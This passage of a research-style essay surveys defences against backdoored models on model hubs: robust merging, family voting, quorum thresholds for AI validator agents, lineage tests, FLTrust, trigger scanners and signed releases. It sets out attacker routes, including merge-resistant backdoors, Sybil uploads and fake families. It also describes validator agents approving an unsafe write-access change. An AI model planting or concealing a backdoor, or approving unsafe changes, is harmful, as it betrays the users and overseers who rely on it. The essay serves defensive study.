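The same property makes the median a poor way to combine different skills. Suppose a user merges a medical, a legal and a coding model, and only the medical model changed a certain weight, by 0.06. Averaging gives a change of 0.02, but the median change is zero. If much of the medical knowledge lies in such weights, a median merge loses it. Robust aggregators cannot distinguish a backdoor from a rare skill, because each is a change that only one model has. Krum would be even less useful here, since it returns one of the original models instead of a combination.

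For each weight, TIES chooses the direction with the greatest total change across the models. This differs from a majority vote because one large change can outweigh several small ones. TIES did about as well as plain averaging in the film-review experiments, with a mean attack success rate of 22.8% compared with 23.1%. Against a merge-resistant backdoor, Zhu and colleagues measured attack success rates of 99.7% with TIES and 96.4% with plain averaging.

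An attacker can also evade rules that treat each weight separately by making a change that is small in every weight but large overall, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains for federated learning. Such a change is harder to filter out when honest contributions already vary a lot, as fine-tunes for different purposes probably do.

The closest comparison of these rules also comes from federated learning. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a backdoor in a system with four participants. The attack succeeded 94.9% of the time with averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum. The median and trimmed mean gave the same result because, with four inputs, both average the middle two values. Krum did well even though its original theorem requires at least five participants to tolerate one bad one.

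Nobody appears to have published a similar test on models from a hub. Arora and colleagues used plain averaging for their Hugging Face models, and the merging methods that Yang and colleagues compared did not include the median, trimmed mean or Krum. Such a test could show how well these rules handle a few tampered fine-tunes, but the outcome for a tampered base is already clear from the arithmetic. For each weight,

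median of (W₀ + τ + δᵢ) = W₀ + τ + median of δᵢ

and the trimmed mean and Krum also carry τ through unchanged.

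## Would counting families instead of models restore the majority?

On the invented hub, tampering with base A can put a backdoor in 60 of the 100 fine-tunes, so a vote that counts every model equally fails. If each of the three families had one vote, base A's family would lose two to one. Counting families therefore restores the majority in this case, provided only one base is bad and the user knows which models belong to which family.

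### Sets that may fail together

A limit of f bad participants treats every group of that size as equally plausible. Hirt and Maurer (1997), in *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation*, replaced the number with an adversary structure, a list of the sets of participants that an adversary might control at once. If a set is on the list, so are all its subsets. They studied secure multi-party computation, in which several players calculate something from their private inputs without revealing them.

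Whether this is possible depends on how much of the group the listed sets can cover:

- Under the two-set condition, no two sets on the list together contain every participant.
- Under the three-set condition, no three sets do.

*General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, 1999) explains when each condition applies. The two-set condition is enough if corrupted players only eavesdrop. If they may also misbehave, the two-set condition is enough only when the players have a broadcast channel that delivers the same message to everyone and can accept a tiny chance of error. Otherwise, they need the three-set condition. When the list contains every group of up to f players, the two-set and three-set conditions become the familiar limits of one half and one third, respectively.

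Suppose any one family on the invented hub may be bad. The list then contains base A's 60 descendants, base B's 25, base C's 15 and all subsets of these. The two largest families, A and B, have only 85 of the hub's 100 models, so no two families cover the hub and the two-set condition holds. All three families together do cover it, so the three-set condition fails. Agreement through unsigned messages would need a fourth family, just as it needs a fourth general to tolerate one traitor. A fourth family of one model would be enough, because no three families would then cover the hub.

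We can infer that the two-set condition is enough for a vote. Suppose all clean models give the same answer, and the user accepts an answer only if the models that disagree with it form a set on the list. The user accepts the clean answer because only bad models disagree with it. The user rejects any other answer because all the clean models disagree with it. If the models that disagree with it formed a set on the list, that set and the set of bad models would together include every model, which the condition rules out.

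The list can also combine different threats. Suppose an attacker may control one whole family and up to s models elsewhere on the hub. The two sets that come closest to covering the hub are family A plus s models from C, and family B plus s other models from C. Together they cover it once 2s reaches 15, so the two-set condition holds for up to seven extra models and fails at eight. Eight models would also give the attacker a majority within family C.

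### Choosing the list from failure probabilities

Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures* (2003), build the list from estimates of reliability. They define a core as a set of processes that are very unlikely to all fail at once, and removing any member would change that. Processes can agree despite Byzantine faults only if every division of them into three groups leaves a core within at least one group, which is another form of the three-set condition.

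Junqueira and Marzullo give an example with five processes. Any two of the first three may fail together, but the fourth and fifth fail only alone. A method that only counts failures must allow for two, and tolerating two Byzantine faults normally takes seven processes. Their method works with five, because no three of the sets of processes that may fail contain all five between them.

They also describe a simple model in which each process has a colour. Processes of the same colour tend to fail together, and those of different colours fail independently. Colours are closely analogous to model families. To check whether a set of processes is a core, one multiplies the failure probabilities of the colours in it.

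If each base has an independent 5% chance of containing a backdoor, any two given bases are both bad with probability 0.25%, and any three with probability 0.0125%. A user who ignores events less likely than 1% can plan for one bad family, and three families are enough for a vote. A user who ignores only events less likely than 0.2% must plan for two bad families and needs at least five families.

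With the original three families, the flat vote fails whenever base A is bad, which happens 5% of the time. The family vote fails when at least two bases are bad, which happens about 0.7% of the time. But this advantage depends on the bases being about equally reliable. If A had a 0.1% chance of being bad, and B and C a 10% chance each, the flat vote would fail 0.1% of the time and the family vote about 1% of the time. Giving small families an equal vote also gives their less careful developers equal influence.

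### Family voting in practice

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested family voting on 17 models that answer questions about images. It grouped them into eight families by developer series and architecture, not by base checkpoint. The largest family, Qwen2.5-VL, had five models. On the main benchmark, VQAv2, the average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

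The method first has the models in each family vote, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Each family then casts one vote for the answer its models chose, weighted by the accuracy of the family's combined answers. In both stages the weight is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, so a family that is right half the time has no influence.

Family voting helped most on questions that the best single model answered correctly but the majority got wrong. These made up 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions in the three benchmarks. The family vote got 18% to 26% of them right, while an accuracy-weighted flat vote got none. A large family with a shared backdoor would create a similar situation, though Bugaud studied only ordinary errors, not attacks.

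Over all questions, the family vote was slightly worse than the flat vote on two of the three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat vote, weighted by accuracy | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| Family vote | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
| Family vote with extra weight for strong families | 87.19 | 85.27 | 64.27 |
| Flat vote with a discount for large families | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |

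On VQAv2, switching from the flat vote to the family vote corrected 375 answers and made 404 correct ones wrong. Most of the new errors were on easier questions, where a few weak families could now outvote a strong one. Accuracy fell most on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, because the Qwen2.5-VL models were especially good at it, while two models from other families were right less than half the time.

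Bugaud argues that family voting beats a flat vote on two-answer questions if errors are more correlated within families than between them, every family is right more than half the time, and the families differ in size. These conditions are only a rough guide for other questions. On GQA, one family was right 41% of the time, yet the family vote still did slightly better than the flat vote.

The discount in the last row of the table is a compromise that roughly halves the weight of each model in a family of five and favours families with at least one strong member. It was more accurate than the flat vote on all three benchmarks, but by at most about 0.3 percentage points. It also protects less against tampering than a strict limit of one vote per family. On the invented hub, base A's family would have a third of the total weight under one vote per family, but about 49% if each model's weight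 were divided by its family's size to the power 0.4, as in Bugaud's method. A single bad model from another family would then give the attacker a majority.

### Rule-following voters that are wrong together

A participant can follow every rule of a voting protocol and still vote for something harmful. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) consider AI agents that decide whether a proposed change to a computer system is safe. They call an agent honest if it follows the protocol, even if its verdict is wrong. For example, an operator asks for write access to a protected system, and enough agents approve, even though the change breaks a security rule. The agents all count as honest because each identified itself correctly, replied on time and signed only one verdict.

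Their model has N validators, of which up to f are Byzantine, and a change needs q signatures. It adds two budgets to f. The first, e, is the largest number of rule-following validators expected to endorse the same unsafe change. The other, u, is the largest number expected to withhold usable support from a safe one, for instance by rejecting it or timing out. Each budget comes with a small permitted probability of being exceeded. The threshold q must satisfy three conditions:

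- q > f + e, so that an unsafe change can't collect enough signatures.
- q > (N + f) / 2, so that two conflicting changes can't both pass.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a safe change can pass even if the Byzantine validators refuse to sign.

Together, these conditions require N to exceed both 2f + e + u and 3f + 2u. If e and u are zero, this is the classical requirement that N exceed 3f. The condition on conflicting changes doesn't include e, because a mistaken validator still signs only one verdict.

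He and Yu illustrate the conditions with two invented groups of seven validators, each with at most one Byzantine member. In the first group, all seven are copies of one model, and He and Yu assume e = 5 and u = 2. Safety then requires seven signatures, but only four are sure to be available for a safe change, so no threshold works. The second group is drawn from three model families. He and Yu assume e = 2 and u = 1 for it, and a threshold of five meets all the conditions.

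The same calculation applies to the choice between counting models and counting families on the invented hub, though applying it here is an inference. Suppose every publisher acts in good faith, so f = 0, but one base may contain a backdoor. If the 100 models are the validators, base A's 60 descendants might all endorse a bad answer or all reject a good one, so e and u are both 60. The threshold would have to be above 60 and at most 40, so no threshold works. If the three families are the validators, e and u are both 1, and a threshold of two works.

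Adding copies can't solve the problem. He and Yu prove that if one family can reach the threshold alone, the chance of an unsafe approval is at least the chance that the whole family shares the relevant fault. They also prove that no rule based only on identities and votes can guarantee a correct decision. A guarantee requires another assumption, such as a limit on shared errors or a trusted way to check the answer.

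### Estimating the budget

To estimate e, an operator runs the validators on test cases with known answers and records how many endorse each unsafe change. He and Yu recommend using the upper end of the confidence interval and repeating the tests at least every 30 days, or sooner if any model changes. They warn that pairwise correlations are not enough, because two groups with the same correlations can differ greatly in how often many members fail together. The effective number of models, which depends on those correlations, therefore can't replace a direct estimate of e.

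Ruling out rare failures takes very large tests. If none of 500 unsafe test cases produces more than two false endorsements, the true rate of cases with three or more could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without such a failure.

Even a test that large could miss a backdoor. The statistics assume that future requests resemble the test cases, but an attacker who knows the trigger can include it in every request. If the test cases lack the trigger, the estimate of e reflects only ordinary errors. This is why He and Yu say that averaging over typical requests is not enough when an adversary can choose the request. They recommend tests with shared poisoned evidence and traps aimed at one model family, but testers can include only the traps they think of.

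An earlier paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), describes a prototype that limits how many validators may come from one model family. Without good evidence about errors within a family, the prototype may treat those errors as fully correlated. In tests based on 500 scenarios, it reduced unsafe approvals from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3%. The prototype also gives some validators a veto and weights votes by past reliability, so this comparison doesn't show how much the family limit contributed.

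### Which models belong to the same family?

Family voting needs a reliable family tree, but publishers declare the parents of their own models. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* that open-weight platforms often have no effective way to verify these claims. A publisher can hide a model's descent, perhaps by deleting some weights and fine-tuning the rest several times, which can make one family look like two. An attacker can also falsely claim a parent to place a model in a family it doesn't belong to.

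Their test asks whether the difference in weights between two models matches the difference in what they know. It first constructs a third model from the weights of the supposed parent and child:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the parent and child, and θ₀ is the parent's weights before its own training. The third model represents what changed during fine-tuning. The test gives all three models a set of probe inputs and converts their responses into vectors. If the child descends from the parent, the parent's vector should roughly equal the sum of the other two.

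Shang and colleagues report that the test reliably identified descent among image classifiers, image generators and language models, even when an adversary tried to disguise it. But the parent's owner must supply θ₀ and the probe inputs, and a hub normally has only the finished weights. Two models can also pass the test without being parent and child, because a match is necessary for descent but not sufficient.

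Older tests have other weaknesses. Fine-tuning or deleting weights can damage a watermark, a hidden mark the owner puts in a model. Some fingerprinting methods compare how two classifiers treat borderline inputs, but fine-tuning can change which inputs are borderline. An earlier lineage test needs the data used for fine-tuning, which a dishonest publisher is unlikely to share.

A family vote also needs evidence that two models are unrelated, which is harder to get than proof of descent. A model that matches no known base may still descend from an unpublished one. Comparing errors can provide further clues. When Bugaud grouped his 17 models into eight clusters using only their errors, the clusters partly matched the real families, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

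Merges complicate the family tree because they have several parents. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) linked each merge to all its parents in a dataset of 2,934 Hugging Face models, some with incomplete records. Using these links to predict benchmark scores raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to seven to ten percentage points, which suggests that related models behave alike. A simple family vote has no obvious place for a merge, but an adversary structure can include it in each parent's family.

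Families can also be connected without sharing weights. A developer may distill a new base from an existing one by training it on the existing model's outputs. Suppose base C was distilled from base A and inherited a fault. A fault in A could then affect 75 models, and a fault in B could affect the other 25. These two sets cover the hub, so the two-set condition fails even though the family tree shows three separate bases. A test for fine-tuning would probably miss the connection because C's weights did not start from A's. Poisoned text in the training data of several bases would create a similar problem.

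In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) measure this kind of dependence by the smallest number of shared causes that could affect enough voters to decide the result. On the invented hub, that number is one for a flat vote, because base A alone has a majority, and two for a family vote. If base C can inherit A's faults, the number for the family vote falls to one. He and Yu prove that discovering more shared ancestry can lower the number but never raise it.

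They also prove that adding voters doesn't help if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the hub gains 40 descendants of a new base D. If an answer still needs 51 votes, base A's 60 descendants can decide the result alone. If the threshold rises to 71, a majority of the 140 models, at least two bases must be bad for a bad answer to win.

### The cost of a false family

Faking a single model is easy, since an attacker can upload near-copies from Sybil accounts. There appears to be no published estimate of how hard it is to fake a family, but the difficulty depends on whether anyone checks descent. If nobody does, the attacker can upload an altered copy of a known model and declare it a new base. Four such uploads would outnumber the three real families on the invented hub, whereas it would take 101 uploads to outnumber its 100 models in a flat vote.

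Reliable lineage tests would force the attacker to train new bases from scratch, which may still be affordable for small models. The largest model in Hu and colleagues' study has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. A rented processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 1,700 hours, which would cost roughly $5,000 at $3 an hour. Four such bases would cost about $20,000, not counting failed attempts, data preparation or staff. A base good enough to compete with the leading open models would cost far more, so requiring a minimum accuracy would make false families more expensive.

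The attacker could also take over real families by uploading bad fine-tunes to them. If each family decides its vote by an internal majority, the two smallest families take the fewest uploads to capture. The attacker needs 26 uploads to outnumber base B's 25 descendants and 16 to outnumber base C's 15, or 42 in total. A family vote is therefore easier to capture through mass uploads than a flat vote, even when every declared parent is correct.

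| Attack on the invented hub | Flat vote | Family vote |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper with base A | Succeeds | Fails |
| Tamper with bases B and C | Fails | Succeeds |
| Poison the training data of all three bases | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Upload bad fine-tunes to existing families | 101 uploads | 42 uploads |
| Declare false families that nobody checks | 101 uploads | 4 uploads |

The table assumes that tampering reaches every descendant and that all tampered models give the same answer.

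A user could avoid both kinds of mass upload by choosing a few established bases and counting only each developer's own release as its family's vote. She would then need to verify only a few developers' identities, which is much easier than checking every publisher on a hub. But this would exclude the specialised fine-tunes that many people visit a hub to find, and the developers' general-purpose models may lack the specialised knowledge needed to check a fine-tune's answers.

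## What can be guaranteed when honest models are a minority?

On the invented hub, backdoors in bases A and B would leave only base C's 15 fine-tunes clean. Honest models would then be a minority whether a user counted models or families, and no rule based only on the models could identify which group to trust. She could settle for a weaker guarantee, that a short list contains a good answer. Otherwise she would have to rely on something besides the majority, such as a few checked examples, a scanner or a publisher's signature.

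### A short list instead of one answer

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what is possible when only a fraction α of the inputs is honest and nobody knows which ones. A list-decodable method returns several answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate to within some error.

Suppose the honest fraction α is 0.2, and 100 inputs form five tight groups of 20, centred on 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. One group is honest, and the attacker has made the other four look just like it. An answer near any one centre is wrong if the honest group is one of the other four. A list of all five centres always contains a good answer, but a list of four fails if it leaves out the honest group's centre.

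The attacker can't make the list much longer, because a group needs roughly as many inputs as the honest one to be a plausible candidate, and 80 bad inputs fill only four such groups. Bad inputs could instead join the honest group, but if they stay close to it they move its centre only a little. The theorem has a setting ε, at most one half, that allows somewhat smaller groups:

list length ≤ 1 / ((1 − ε)α)

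error ≤ C · σ · √(log(2/α) / (αε))

Here σ measures how widely the honest inputs are spread, and C is a constant the theorem does not specify. With α = 0.2, setting ε to 0.1 gives at most five candidates. Raising ε to 0.5 allows up to ten but cuts the error bound by more than half.

A hub user could apply the same idea to questions with fixed answers, though this is an inference. If she believes that at least 15 of the 100 models are clean and would all answer correctly, she can keep every answer that at least 15 models give. At most six answers can qualify, and the right one is among them even if the prompt contains a trigger. If the descendants of A and B all gave the same bad answer, only that answer and the right one would qualify. She must then check the candidates, which is easy for a sum and hard for a medical diagnosis. She no longer needs an honest majority, but she still has to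 trust that a minimum number of models are honest and that whoever checks the list is reliable.

The approach is much less promising for weights. Charikar and colleagues' result for estimating an average requires at least d/α inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. With a billion weights and α = 0.2, it would require at least five billion fine-tunes, more than a thousand times the number of models on Hugging Face.

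### Choosing from the list with verified examples

Charikar and colleagues also defined a semi-verified model, in which the user has a few inputs known to come from the honest source. In the five-group example, a user with a single verified input of 19 would choose the group centred on 20. If the inputs are noisier, the user needs more of them, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates on the list. Suppose each verified input rules out any given wrong candidate half the time. With five candidates, seven inputs leave an average of 4/2⁷, or about 0.03, wrong ones. With ten candidates, it takes about one more input to keep the average about as low.

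The user could ignore the untrusted inputs and average her verified ones, but a small sample gives a poor average when each input has many values. With k verified inputs of d values each, the expected squared error can be as high as dσ²/k, which is 100σ² when k = 10 and d = 1,000. The error bound for the list doesn't grow with d. However, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced imprecise lists, so even a perfect choice from one gave an imprecise answer.

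Verified examples can help choose between candidate models only if the models behave differently on those examples. If a clean model and a backdoored one behave identically until a trigger appears, any number of verified examples without the trigger will fit both.

### Scoring contributions against trusted data

Two methods from distributed training use a small trusted dataset to judge each worker's contribution directly. In Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, introduced, the server tries out each gradient u on a few validation examples and gives it the score

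score(u) = L(x) − L(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

L is the error on those examples, x the current weights and γ the learning rate. The first two terms measure how much the gradient would reduce the error. The last term penalises large changes, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. The server drops the b lowest-scoring gradients and averages the rest.

Zeno needs only one honest worker, provided b, the number of gradients the server discards, is at least f, the number of bad workers. The server then keeps no more gradients than there are honest workers, so the best gradient it keeps scores at least as high as the best honest one, the second at least as high as the second-best honest one, and so on. A bad worker's gradient can enter the average only if it scores about as well as honest gradients.

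Xie and colleagues tested Zeno with 20 workers training an image classifier. When 12 of them used wrong labels or sent reversed gradients, Zeno converged in every experiment, unlike plain averaging, the median and Krum. Zeno used four validation images in each round, which the server drew after the gradients arrived so that bad workers couldn't tailor their gradients to them.

Dropping too many gradients has a cost. With n workers, one of the error terms in Zeno's guarantee is proportional to

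(b − f + 1)(n − f) / (n − b)²

Zeno's convergence bound multiplies the variance of the honest gradients by (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)², where m is the number of workers, q is the number of bad workers, and b is the number of gradients the server discards. With 20 workers, 12 of them bad, this factor is 0.125 if the server discards 12 gradients and 2.5 if it discards 16. If the server assumes the worst and keeps only one gradient, the factor is 64.

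FLTrust, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, doesn't need an estimate of f. The server trains on its own small "root" dataset to get a reference update g₀, then gives each worker's update gᵢ a trust score:

tᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

An update that points away from the server's gets a score of zero. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them by trust:

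combined update = Σ tᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ tᵢ

For example, if an honest update has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the server's update and two malicious updates have similarities of 0.2 and −0.5, their weights are 80%, 20% and 0%. Making a malicious update longer doesn't increase its influence.

FLTrust trained a digit classifier to a 4% error rate with 100 root examples and 60% of workers colluding against it, the same rate as plain averaging without an attack. The workers' data also improved accuracy. In a version of the test where workers held different mixes of digits, the error rate was 21% when training on the root set alone and 5% with FLTrust.

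Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the final model's error that holds for any number of malicious workers, including all of them. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the root data, and the bound gets tighter as the amount of root data grows. The proof assumes an error function with a single lowest point, which large neural networks do not have.

### What the trusted data must cover

Both guarantees require trusted data that represent the whole task. Zeno's validation error must equal the true error on average, and FLTrust's proof assumes the root data come from the same distribution as the workers' data. *XFED* (2026) reports that FLTrust became less accurate and easier to attack as more of its root examples came from a single class.

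Representative data can still lack the backdoor's trigger. If two gradients are the same size and reduce the error on clean examples equally, Zeno gives them the same score even if one also plants a backdoor. FLTrust is more likely to distinguish them because it compares the direction of the updates instead of their effect on the examples. It can give a backdoored update less weight, but much of that update usually comes from ordinary training and points in a similar direction to the server's update.

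Experiments with FLTrust show both its benefit and its limit. In tests by Cao and colleagues, it kept attack success at or below 3% on six datasets, but the attackers greatly enlarged their updates, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels that enlargement. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested it against backdoors without this enlargement, in a classifier of simple sketches with ten participants and 1,000 root images.

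| Malicious participants | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust never excluded any participant completely. When half the participants were malicious, it reduced their share of the total weight from 50% to 27%, and attack success was still rising slowly when training ended. When all participants were malicious, it could only reweight poisoned updates against each other. The poisoned updates still got positive trust scores because 80% of each malicious participant's data was clean.

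FLTrust did worse in a network-security test in *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026). Two of ten participants planted a backdoor that made attack traffic containing a trigger look harmless. With a strong trigger, meaning a large change to the input, the attack succeeded 93% of the time under FLTrust and 95% under plain averaging. With a much weaker trigger, it succeeded 23% of the time under FLTrust and 40% under plain averaging. On another dataset, FLTrust cut the success rate of a strong trigger from nearly 100% to 59%.

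Tusar and Sazid then tested how much it helps a defender to know the attacker's trigger. Under their method, which also scores participants on clean trusted data, attacks succeeded 49% of the time. When they added the exact trigger to some of the trusted examples and penalised participants whose models reacted to it, the rate fell to 12%. They argue that earlier defences of this type often looked effective because their designers had assumed the defender would know the trigger.

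A hub user could borrow FLTrust's idea by fine-tuning the base on her own trusted data and comparing other fine-tunes' weight changes with her own. This use of FLTrust is an inference, and it has other problems. Honest fine-tunes made for other purposes might change the weights in unrelated directions and so be given almost no weight. Her fine-tune would also start from the shared base, so any tampering there would cancel out, as it does when an auditor compares siblings, and she would have to trust the base as well as her data.

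### Scanning one model by itself

A scanner that examines a single model needs neither honest siblings nor a clean base for comparison. Researchers at Microsoft built one for language models, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples used to train them. The scanner works in four steps:

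1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collect what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often include poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. Find text fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer departs from the usual one. Keep the ten fragments with the strongest signs.
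4. Test these ten on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, including 45 they had made themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that responded to the trigger with a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the cases it missed, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring fragments or did not rank in the top ten. The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because part of one often works too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

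The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in a scan of 100,000 clean language models.

The last step also depends on which kind of harm the scanner measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed outputs and another for security flaws in code. Other harms, such as leaking private data, might need their own measures. The tests covered only backdoors with fixed triggers, planted by fine-tuning on example answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner is less reliable when the trigger leads to varied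 outputs, and it should be only one of several defences.

Triggers based on meaning instead of exact wording seem much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer such triggers from a model's internal state, given knowledge of the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

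The broadest assessment of these methods comes from TrojAI, a backdoor research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, launched in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main strategies. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when a reference set is available. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to find the trigger, takes more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. However, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis", because there are far too many possible inputs to search. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids most of that search when the model leaks its trigger.

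A detected trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. TrojAI's researchers found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these too. Repairing a model after detection is also unreliable. Reese and colleagues report that existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be certain of having removed it completely.

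Scanners do not need an honest majority, but they rely on an assumption about the traces that backdoors leave. Their clear advantage on a hub is that they can examine a base model directly. Scanning base A might reveal a backdoor that all 60 descendants share and that no comparison among them would show. But a clean result would not rule out a backdoor that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the base.

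### Signed releases and training records

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including checks on a model's provenance. A digital signature is the simplest such check. The publisher uses a secret key to sign a short fingerprint of the file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If someone changes even one weight, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

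Signatures would help most against altered copies and impersonation. The fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that topped Hugging Face's trending list could not have carried a valid signature from OpenAI. But users would have to know OpenAI's real public key and check the signature against it. An attacker can also steal a key, or create a new one for each Sybil account. Quantising a model produces a new file, which the original signature doesn't cover. Since accounts other than Qwen's publish nearly all the GGUF conversions of Qwen models, most people who run one at home would be relying on the converter's signature.

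Signatures would expose a developer who gave one customer a different file from everyone else, just as they expose a commander who sends conflicting orders in the Byzantine generals problem. They can't expose a commander who signs the same bad order for everyone, but the generals problem doesn't require them to, since the loyal lieutenants still act alike. Signatures also can't expose a developer who signs a backdoored base model and releases it to everyone, so a user who relies on them is trusting one publisher instead of a majority.

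A reproducible training record goes further by listing the parent model, training data, code, settings and random seed, so that someone else can repeat the training and compare the resulting weights. A match shows that the record accounts for the weights, which rules out secret edits afterwards and confirms the declared parent. Family voting would then have a reliable lineage to work from. But repeating the training takes about as much computing power as the original run, which is practical for many fine-tunes but not for a large base model. Different processors can also round numbers differently, so an honest rerun may not match exactly.

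Users who can check a model's training records still have to trust its parent model and training data. If the data contain poisoned examples, an exact rerun of the training reproduces the backdoor. Auditors can inspect the data, though poisoned examples may look harmless individually. On the invented hub, perfect records could prove that the publishers of all 60 descendants of base A had fine-tuned it honestly, but all 60 models could still have base A's backdoor.
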